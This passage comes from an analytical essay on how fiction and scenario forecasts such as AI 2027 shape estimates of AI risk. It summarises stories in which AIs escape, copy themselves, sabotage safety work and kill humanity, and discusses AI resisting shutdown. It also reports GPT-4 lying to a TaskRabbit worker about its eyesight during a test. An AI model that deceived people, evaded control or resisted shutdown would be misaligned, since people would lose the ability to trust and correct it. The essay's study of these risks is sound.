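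Even so, Forster needed a date for the collapse of humanity, and his narrator says that we may date it from the day the beds fail to appear all over the world. Later, the communication system fails without warning while Vashti is giving a lecture. The lights go out, the air fails, and an airship crashes through the city as she and her son Kuno are dying.

Forster's decline is also easier to notice than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the milder version of their scenario, the economy grows and people live well while their influence shrinks, so they have nothing like the bad smell in Forster's story to complain about. Kuno comes close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument when he tells his mother that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them. But the Machine needs people to mend it, and it stops because they have forgotten how. An economy of AIs that could repair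 themselves might carry on indefinitely.

The people in the story don't recognize the slow failure they are living through. When the beds stop coming, they decide that somebody must be meddling with the Machine to make himself king.

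## Can fiction avoid these distortions?

A writer can break the usual conventions, as Forster did by leaving out both the villain and the hero who saves everyone. Several later writers have tried to portray AI realistically, some in hard science fiction and others in rationalist fiction, in which characters reason well and plots follow from stated rules instead of convenience. A few study AI for a living and wrote stories to persuade people that it is dangerous.

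Each of these works can be checked for six distortions: an AI with human motives, an AI that people can beat, a lone hero, a single AI character, a threatening body, and a crisis that lasts as long as the plot needs.

### Three works of hard science fiction

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers open an archive billions of years old and wake a superintelligence called the Blight. They believe they are in control while it grows inside their network, and many of them die trying to leave. The Blight has hardly any personality. It expands and uses people as remote-controlled equipment. It can also take over a friendly alien species, because long ago something like it designed the carts they ride on and built in a backdoor that nobody had any reason to look for.

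The novel has to continue after such an opening, so Vinge moved most of the action to regions where, by his own rule, superintelligence cannot work, and he supplied a weapon as old as the Blight for one man to set off. He did get away from the single character, though not with an AI. Much of the book takes place among packs of doglike animals, and each pack thinks as one person. Vinge told Lightspeed that readers' familiarity with dogs saved him a lot of explaining, but a novelist writing about a language model running as 100,000 copies can't rely on anything so familiar.

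Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) begins with software assembling a new mind until the mind realises that it exists. Most of the characters live as software, and the novel has no villain. Its disaster is a burst of radiation from two colliding stars, which kills most of the people who still have biological bodies. Later the characters make a thousand copies of their whole society and send them to different stars, where the copies have different experiences. Egan avoids most of the distortions, but his software people are still curious and lonely in ways that readers will recognise. None of them is a superintelligence with plans for everybody else, so nobody in the novel has to beat one.

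Ted Chiang's novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010) is the most ordinary of the three. A company sells digital creatures that learn like children, then goes out of business. A few owners keep their creatures and look after them for years. The virtual world where the creatures live becomes obsolete, and moving them to a new one costs more than the owners can afford. A company that wants to sell sexual companions offers to pay. No single person decides the outcome, and most of the pressure comes from the market.

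Chiang's story has almost none of the six distortions, but its central premise looks wrong in 2026. He supposed that a mind worth having needs years of individual upbringing, whereas developers have produced very capable language models by training them on text for months. He was more accurate about what happens to people attached to software when its maker stops supporting it. A story without the distortions avoids some known sources of error, but its author still has to guess how the technology will work.

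Few writers have tried even this much. Walton looked mainly at short science fiction of the past decade and found that most of it ignores machine learning. Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) takes up one real problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model made a decision. But Walton points out that its narrator, the robot Klara, often explains herself and is hard to understand only in the way that people are.

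### Stories by people who worry about AI

*Crystal Society* (2016) is a novel by Max Harms, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Its robot contains several minds, each with one goal. One wants knowledge, another wants safety, and the narrator, Face, wants people to know and admire it. The minds bargain for control of the body. Like CelestAI in *Friendship Is Optimal*, each has a goal that is easy to state but that no person has in quite that form. Readers can follow Face because it needs to understand people and spends the book studying them. But the minds share one humanlike robot, and they run on a mysterious crystal that engineers can't reproduce, which helps the plot by keeping the AI from copying itself everywhere.

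Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made fewer concessions to storytelling in the short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022). A technology company's model has been trained on a great deal of writing about AI, including stories in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. It works out that it might be such an AI and behaves accordingly. It copies itself across the internet, and humanity loses within days. The researcher who started the training run barely notices. The story has no contest and hardly any characters to care about, which readers tolerate more easily in a short story than in a novel.

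Yudkowsky and Soares tell a longer extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which acquires preferences that nobody intended. It escapes, makes money, runs many copies of itself and releases a disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Sable begins well short of superintelligence, which gives the reader time to follow its plans.

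The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals its best model. Staff then notice signs that a newer model is sabotaging safety work, somebody leaks the evidence, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and the AI spends two years building up robots and factories before it kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

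| Work | Human motives | Beatable AI | Lone hero | Single AI character | Threatening body | Plot-driven speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Avoided | Kept | Kept | Kept | Avoided | Partly |
| *Diaspora* | Kept | Does not arise | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" | Partly | Does not arise | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
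| *Crystal Society* | Partly | Partly | Avoided | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Partly | Avoided | Avoided |
| The Sable story | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Partly | Avoided | Partly |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Partly | Avoided | Partly |

Another reader might score some of these differently, but no work here combines an unbeatable superintelligence with a novel's worth of characters. The three stories in which the AI wins outright are a short story, part of a book of argument, and a forecast.

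### Choosing events to suit a conclusion

A writer who ignores what audiences want may still choose events for reasons other than how likely they are. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone will write a story in which it does, and would write the same story if that belief were wrong. The Sable story is therefore evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, which the title of their book already states.

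*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, complains that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, where a reader would expect evidence. Even some people who accept the book's conclusion think its argument is weak, though they would like critics to answer the strongest case for that conclusion, not only the book's.

The Sable story is more useful as a reply to people who say they can't see how software could harm anyone. Answering them takes only one possible path to harm, and it doesn't matter that the author picked it. Readers can object to a particular step, such as the escape. But showing that a path is possible doesn't show that it is likely, and a book whose title says that everyone dies has to show much more than a possibility.

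Critics say similar things about *AI 2027*. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus welcomes the attempt to shake people out of their passivity, but calls the result "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thinks its narrative techniques persuade readers more than its forecasting does. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 compares it to fan fiction, whose writers can leave out much of the groundwork because their readers already know the setting. If that is right, readers who already expect a superintelligence may accept steps that a newcomer would question.

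The sharpest dispute of this kind is about a dialogue by Yudkowsky, who made the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence well known. In "On Fleshling Safety" (2025), two machines called Klurl and Trapaucius argue about newly discovered creatures made of flesh. Trapaucius is sure the creatures will be obedient, because obedience is the simplest and most natural way to think. Klurl replies that minds could turn out in many other ways and gives examples, which come true because the creatures are human beings.

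One reader accused Yudkowsky of committing his own fallacy. Yudkowsky had introduced the dialogue as best considered nonfiction in a fictional frame, so its outcome seemed to count as part of the argument, and he had arranged for Klurl's guesses to be right. In the reader's parody, two people discuss whether a random device will print 8,888,888,888. One gives silly reasons why it won't, and the other dismisses them. The device then prints that number, which makes the second person look wise even though they had no reason to expect it.

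Another reader defended the dialogue, arguing that Klurl doesn't predict that the examples will come true, only that Trapaucius has no right to rule them out. The reader added that the examples are hardly fictional, since they describe us. Every story needs an outcome, and a fair story has a representative one. Most people would call a story fair if a woman fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds, but not if she prays and then wins the lottery, although that also happens in real life.

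The critic still objected that Yudkowsky could have shown many near misses instead of one perfect match. The defender's test is good, but it also shows why the dialogue can't settle anything. We can apply the test to woodworking because we already know roughly how often classes help. Nobody knows how often a new kind of mind turns out obedient, so people will judge the dialogue fair or unfair by what they already believe about AI.

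A more serious objection is that Yudkowsky gave Klurl's opponent, Trapaucius, a weak argument, much as thriller writers give the AI a weakness so that the hero can win. Trapaucius thinks obedience comes naturally to any mind. Most people who are optimistic about current models think instead that developers have trained it into these particular models, well enough to be useful. They might be wrong, but Klurl never has to answer their argument.

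### What *AI 2027* gains and loses as a story

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had reasons for writing a story besides persuasion. Lifland, one of the co-authors, says in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what would happen at each stage. A writer who has to get a story from March to April must work that out. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies.

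Writing the scenario exposed at least one problem that a list of risks would probably have hidden. Lifland and his colleagues tried to write a hopeful ending that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than a pause of two or three months, but they couldn't find a course of international politics that seemed realistic and allowed that much time. Their failure is weak evidence that no such path exists, because others might do better, but it showed them that their hopeful ending depended on a short pause being enough.

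The story form also made the forecast hard to correct. Lifland told AXRP that the team could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Kokotajlo's own median date moved later while they were working. In an ordinary forecast he could have changed one number, but the story kept its original dates.

The story also needed a small cast. *AI 2027* has one leading company, OpenBrain, with rivals three to nine months behind. The plot relies on that lead, since the AI wins over OpenBrain and then the government. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, suggested that if three companies were equally advanced, an AI that had won over one of them might influence only a third of the government. Lifland wasn't sure, because officials might trust just one company.

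### What realism cannot repair

A careful author still has to follow one path, and Lifland gives an example that shows why no path can be typical in every way. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. An author who always writes down the most likely development will leave it out every month. Over two years, however, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the story omits something that is more likely than not to happen. If the author includes an extraordinary event, it has to be a particular one in a particular month, which critics can fairly call very unlikely. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events.

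Specific details can mislead readers even when the author knows they are guesses. In *AI 2027*, the AI comes to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalls giving that motive a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says that any specific goal would have been unlikely. He also thinks a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, is less than 50% likely to kill all humans, since keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. Several of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. So even supposing that the AI had already taken control, its writers thought the deaths in 2030, which many readers will remember best, were roughly as likely as not.

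Yudkowsky's objection that scenes can't contain probabilities applies to forecasters as much as to novelists. Lifland can tell an interviewer that the odds are even, but the story has to show everyone either alive or dead.

### Endings, odds and notes

*AI 2027* has a second ending partly because its authors worried that a single one would make them look too certain. This helps, but two endings can suggest even odds, and the authors thought the race ending was more likely. They say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome when they wrote that ending, but they wrote the second to show a more hopeful one. Both endings share the same fast progress up to the vote where they split, so neither shows AI stalling.

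Vinge recommended a stronger version of this remedy. He told *Lightspeed* that anyone with a firm idea of the future should also work out a scenario in which it fails to happen, and explain plausibly why. He did so in a talk called "What If the Singularity Does Not Happen?", a question that underlies his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. An author who can write only one of the two scenarios convincingly may have learned something about themselves rather than about the future.

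Stated probabilities help readers who look at them. *AI 2027* has forecasts in a panel beside the text and more in its supplements, but its title gives one year. Many people thought the authors were predicting that superhuman AI would probably arrive by 2027, when that was only the year they considered most likely. The difference can be large. Suppose the chance of arrival is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and smaller in every later year. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but superhuman AI is still slightly more likely than not to arrive after 2029. The authors added a note about this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

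Notes and links let a reader check particular steps in a story. Branwen's story links to research papers throughout, so a sceptical reader can find out whether anyone has seen a model do something similar. But a paper can support one step without making the whole sequence of events likely, and a page full of references may give the impression that it does.

*Slopworld 2035* keeps the story and the evidence apart. In it, the pseudonymous critic titotal imagines a future in which the danger comes from mediocre AI that people trust too much. The story starts with the decline of a small architecture firm and ends in nuclear war. titotal says that it is not a forecast and probably won't happen, and lists present-day warning signs, with sources, in a separate part. Someone who dislikes the story can still use the list. The story is detailed and its thesis is nearly the opposite of *AI 2027*'s,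 which shows that a skilled writer can make either future feel real.

titotal later criticised the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* in detail. Lifland accepts some of those criticisms, and the team changed the model. titotal also objected to people making serious life decisions on the basis of such work, which *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply, sums up as "a shoddy toy model stapled to a sci-fi short story". The reply praises the technical criticism but finds titotal too confident about what follows from it. People choosing a career have to assume something about the future, and a flawed model that they can inspect may serve them better than a hunch. That is a defence of the model, however, and it doesn't cover the story attached to it.

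### How the predictions have held up

People can check a forecast with dates against events, which is its great advantage over *The Terminator*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares the first nine months of the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, with what happened. In February 2026, the group estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a development that takes 12 months in the story would take about 18 in reality. The scenario predicted that the best score on one coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

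By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) notes that *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. The scenario gave the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

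Then the scenario began to look too slow in its account of how much AI speeds up AI development. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if this is right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario in November. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. METR's estimate is rough, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would be unsurprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, found many people revising their forecasts, but also many sceptics.

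These verdicts are less independent than they look, because Todd takes his figure for the overall pace from the authors. *AI 2027 tracker*, a reader's separate count from April 2026, set aside nine predictions that could not be tested yet and found that 27 of the other 44 (61%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. That is a good record for a story with so many details, although some of the predictions were easy. The authors say that one passage, about how companies train their models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

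The story's political predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones. In the section "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, China combines its AI companies into one national effort. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this does not seem to have happened. It lists public attention to AI as the biggest error, though the forecasters suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. The leading American companies were also much closer together at the end of 2025 than in the story, with a gap of at most two months. A single leader and a single foreign rival make a plot easier to follow, so the storytelling filter may have contributed to the errors about China and the American companies, but so few errors can't establish that.

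The predictions that have come true so far are mostly about speed. They are good evidence that Kokotajlo and his colleagues understand how fast AI is improving, but not that an AI will deceive its makers and kill nearly everyone, because fast progress in coding was about as likely whether AI turns out friendly or hostile. The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event before the committee's vote, so these predictions can't support one ending over the other.

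## Do stories make AI seem more dangerous than it is, or less?

In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI kills nearly everyone. In most other stories about hostile AI, the machines attack but people win. Someone who thinks a real AI is unlikely to attack can complain that these stories make AI look too dangerous, while someone who thinks people would lose can complain that they make it look too safe. Critics have made both complaints about the *Terminator* films.

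### The case that stories exaggerate

When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator* reported that AI researchers feared the film would mislead the public. The article compared such films to *Jaws*, which gave many people a view of sharks that science doesn't support. Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook, said that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen".

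Anyone can check *Jaws* against records of shark attacks, but Grefenstette could only compare fictional AI with the AI of his day. He said progress still came from systems with specific skills in controlled settings. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, added that the best systems could not control the body of a mouse. In 2026 a single model can write software, translate a contract and discuss a film, so Grefenstette's reason no longer holds, though his conclusion may still turn out to be right.

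Other arguments don't depend on the date. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence and that drive went together in our ancestors, who were often violent primates, but female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Because AI systems did not evolve, Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct. Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, similarly observes that many science fiction nightmares depend on an AI with a humanlike drive to survive.

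This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would want power for its own sake, but an AI could also resist shutdown as a step towards some other goal. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, makes that argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies there that intelligence doesn't work this way, since a person you ask for a cup of coffee won't start gathering all the resources in the world. She is right about that, but the same person will look for another way in if somebody has locked the kitchen door, so a mind can work around interference without wanting to rule the world. How far an AI would go depends on what else it cares about, and we can't learn that from films.

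These sceptics trace the fear mainly to sources other than films. Zador and LeCun point to our history as primates. Mitchell, following the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, thinks people model their fantasies about AI on large corporations, which pursue profit whatever the damage. National Geographic does blame a film, writing that HAL planted the idea of machines we can no longer control. HAL may have spread that idea, but Samuel Butler had already written about a catastrophe caused by machines in an 1863 piece, and robots killed nearly everyone in the play *R.U.R.* decades before HAL.

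People can also exaggerate real events by retelling them as though they were films. In a test, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to help it with a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out robots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told this story on television as if the plan had been GPT-4's own. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that researchers had told the model to hire somebody, given it a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track. The model did invent the lie about its eyesight, but the full account is much weaker evidence that an AI will scheme when nobody has asked it to.

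Harari's version left out the researchers. Hermann borrows the term "sociotechnical blindness" for this habit of overlooking the people who build, run and monitor AI systems. She thinks fictional AI exaggerates one danger and, by encouraging this blindness, draws attention away from discrimination, exploitation and surveillance.

It isn't clear that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which accounts of existential risk raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms. Governments and funders might still neglect those harms, but the experiment could not test that. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the claim that talk of existential risk increases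 hype and investment, and find no evidence for it. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so he has an interest in the answer. Both papers are about serious warnings, and a film about killer robots could have a different effect.

### The case that stories reassure

As Bostrom pointed out, films hardly ever show humankind suddenly going extinct. Even in stories about extinction, somebody usually survives to watch it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) as an early work on the subject. In the novel, Lionel lives to see everyone else die, mostly of plague.

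Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace the pattern to the myth of the great flood, in which a god punishes humanity with a single disaster and one man, forewarned, builds a boat. They see the same elements in current thinking, including speculation about an AI that destroys us because we built it too hastily, and plans to sit out a catastrophe in a bunker. They write that people can also tell stories about slow disasters that are nobody's fault, but "these are not such good stories".

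Stories could limit how bad a future people can imagine. When Vicsek and Pinter asked a student in Budapest for a very negative future, he described a civil war between humans and robots and called it the worst he could imagine. He said people might live in smaller civilisations afterwards. One student is weak evidence, but even his worst case included survivors. skluug suggests that if superintelligence is part of the danger, the honest description of it is "worse than *Terminator*".

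Bostrom wrote only that correcting for good-story bias would "possibly" raise the probability of existential disasters as a group. Whether it does depends on which outcomes gain the probability taken from the heroic story. Suppose a film fan gives a 40% chance to an attack that heroes defeat, 5% to human extinction, and 55% to a future with neither. The fan then decides that the heroic story is overrated and lowers its chance by 30 percentage points. If all 30 points go to the future with neither, the chance of extinction stays at 5%. If 10 go to extinction without a fight and the other 20 go to the future with neither, the chance of extinction rises to 15%.

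Good-story bias doesn't show whether a film fan should think AI is more dangerous or less. A future in which AI causes no disaster is also boring, and would be at least as hard to sell to a studio as sudden extinction. The lack of films about sudden extinction isn't evidence either way, because studios would avoid making them whether it was likely or not.

Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers nuclear war, engineered diseases and many other threats as well as AI, and he reached it mainly by considering the technologies themselves. He thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in a conventional war. So he agrees with Zador and LeCun that the war in *The Terminator* is the wrong thing to fear, though he is much more worried about AI than they are.

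### Three estimates instead of one

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. If danger means the chance that people permanently lose control to AI, it has three parts:

danger = (chance of a hostile attempt × chance that people lose if there is one) + chance that people lose control without any attempt

All the numbers below are invented. The first row belongs to an imaginary viewer who believes what films show, which few real viewers do.

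| Whose estimate | Hostile attempt | People lose if there is one | Control lost without an attempt | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer who believes films | 50% | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| A worried forecaster | 10% | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| A sceptical forecaster | 2% | 50% | 1% | 2% |

Films make a hostile attempt by AI seem likely because a plot needs conflict. They make human defeat seem unlikely because writers give the AI a weakness, and they give viewers no sense of the odds of a slow loss of control with no villain. This omission bothers some specialists too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one named the idea that it comes from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that build up slowly.

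Both forecasters think the viewer is badly wrong about each part, but they disagree about the total. If the worried forecaster's 11% is right, films make AI look less than a quarter as dangerous as it is, while if the sceptic's 2% is right, they make it look slightly too dangerous. The viewer's total is close to the sceptic's only by luck, because a chance of attack that is 25 times too high almost cancels out the other two errors.

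Correcting only one of the viewer's mistakes is therefore risky. Suppose the viewer reads that real machines don't resent people, and lowers the chance of a hostile attempt from 50% to the worried forecaster's 10%. If the viewer still thinks heroes nearly always win, the total falls to 0.5%, which is further from 11% than before. With the sceptic's 2% for an attempt, the total would be 0.1%, a twentieth of the sceptic's own estimate. So an article that only explains why Skynet is unrealistic could leave readers with a worse estimate than the film did.

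The opposite correction is no better. A viewer who learns that a superintelligence would probably win, but still expects attacks as often as films show them, ends up with an estimate of 30%.

It is hard to say whether stories make AI seem more or less dangerous overall, because that requires deciding which forecaster is closer to the truth. Avin (2024) points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that experts who try to give guidance about the future of AI also tend to do poorly. Unlike screenwriters, who don't have to explain the 5%, experts have at least given reasons that other people can challenge.

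The answer also depends on what counts as danger. The formula leaves out the surveillance and discrimination that concern Hermann, because a government can use AI to oppress people without losing control of it. If those harms count, films that ignore them look more reassuring.

### "That's science fiction"

People also use films to dismiss warnings. H. G. Wells complained about something similar in an 1897 essay on human extinction that Beard and Torres quote. He wrote that if a novelist described this "sober probability" in a story, every reviewer in London would call it impossible.

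Carafano (2020) gives a modern example in *AI Robopocalypse*. After listing films in which computers go bad, he writes that real machines threaten us no more than vampires do. The comparison doesn't support his claim, because vampires are imaginary and engineers are spending billions on building AI. He later argues that as an AI's tasks become more complex, the possibilities it must consider grow exponentially, so it could never handle a problem as large as fighting humanity. This is a proper argument that doesn't depend on films, but it is weak. The possibilities in chess also grow exponentially, yet programs beat every human player without examining them all. A human general faces the same growth in possibilities and still manages to fight.

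A claim can resemble fiction and still have good support from elsewhere. Wells described atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which Leo Szilard read in 1932. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Russell, 2016) recounts that Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. His idea sounded like science fiction, but whether it would work depended on how neutrons behave.

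The Rutherford story is itself filtered evidence. Russell tells it because the sceptic was wrong, and people seldom retell the many cases in which a sceptic dismissed something as moonshine and was right. The story is therefore evidence that a confident dismissal can fail, but not of how often that happens.

Some people who worry about AI welcome comparisons to the Terminator films. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias argues that the useful part of the films happens offscreen, when the military hands its weapons to a computer that then treats everyone as a threat. He thinks that if the films annoy AI researchers who aren't worried, that is good evidence that worried ones should use them. The annoyance may be evidence that the films get attention, but the comparison could still be wrong.

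skluug cites a success of this kind. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that two films about impacts from space, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, coincided with growing political support for defending the Earth against asteroids. But astronomers had also recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the public had a real impact to think about as well as two invented ones. Campaigners on AI takeover have plenty of films and nothing like the comet.

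Denying the resemblance can also backfire. skluug points out that if you say the danger is nothing like *Terminator* and then describe a machine that kills everyone, your listeners will think they have misunderstood or that you are hiding something. A more honest reply would drop the time travel and the gunfights but keep the idea of a system that resists shutdown to finish its task, because there is an argument for that idea.

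Sounding like a film is still a reason to check a story's details. Harari's story about the captcha was suspiciously neat, and the transcripts showed that he had left a lot out. But someone who rejected it just because it sounded like a film would have missed that the model did lie to a stranger.

### Researchers who read science fiction

Unlike the two forecasters in the table, real forecasters may not have reached their estimates independently of stories. Beard and Torres write that early exposure to speculative fiction has "undoubtedly" been a strong personal influence on many scholars of existential risk. They don't cite a survey, but speculative fiction and writing about existential risk do overlap. For example, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov also wrote what they call the first book-length non-fiction treatment of possible existential catastrophes, *A Choice of Catastrophes*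 (1979).

The worried forecaster's 10% for a hostile attempt may itself come partly from films, which supports the people who think stories exaggerate. If films doubled the figure and it should be 5%, the danger would be 8% instead of 11%, which is still more than three times the viewer's total.

But a researcher who took the AI villain from fiction may also have learned from it to expect a single, direct disaster. Beard and Hobson think the field has paid too much attention to such disasters, the modern equivalents of the flood, and needs to consider more complicated ones. If the worried forecaster has underrated slow loss of control for this reason, and its probability should be 10% instead of 5%, the total risk rises again, from 8% to 13%. Fiction's influence on researchers therefore makes their estimates less certain, but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

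Fiction can also make a researcher too hopeful. Arc recounts that Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to help bring about the singularity, a name that Vinge had popularised. In 1998, Yudkowsky had declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity. He decided only later that AI threatened everyone's survival. According to Grba (2025), speculative thinking about AI drives industry practices as well as academic work on existential hazards, so the people building AI may have picked up their hopes in the same way.

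Films about dangerous AI can lower people's estimates of the danger as well as raise them. A researcher who is tired of seeing a robot pictured above every article about AI has a motive to play down anything that sounds like *The Terminator*, and so does a campaigner who wants to be taken seriously.

Researchers also change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with fiction. In 2019 Bengio told BBC News that he disliked the *Terminator* films, that superintelligent AI was very far off, and that people should worry more about how humans abuse AI. AI became much more capable over the next four years, and by 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues note, he was writing about catastrophic risk from it.
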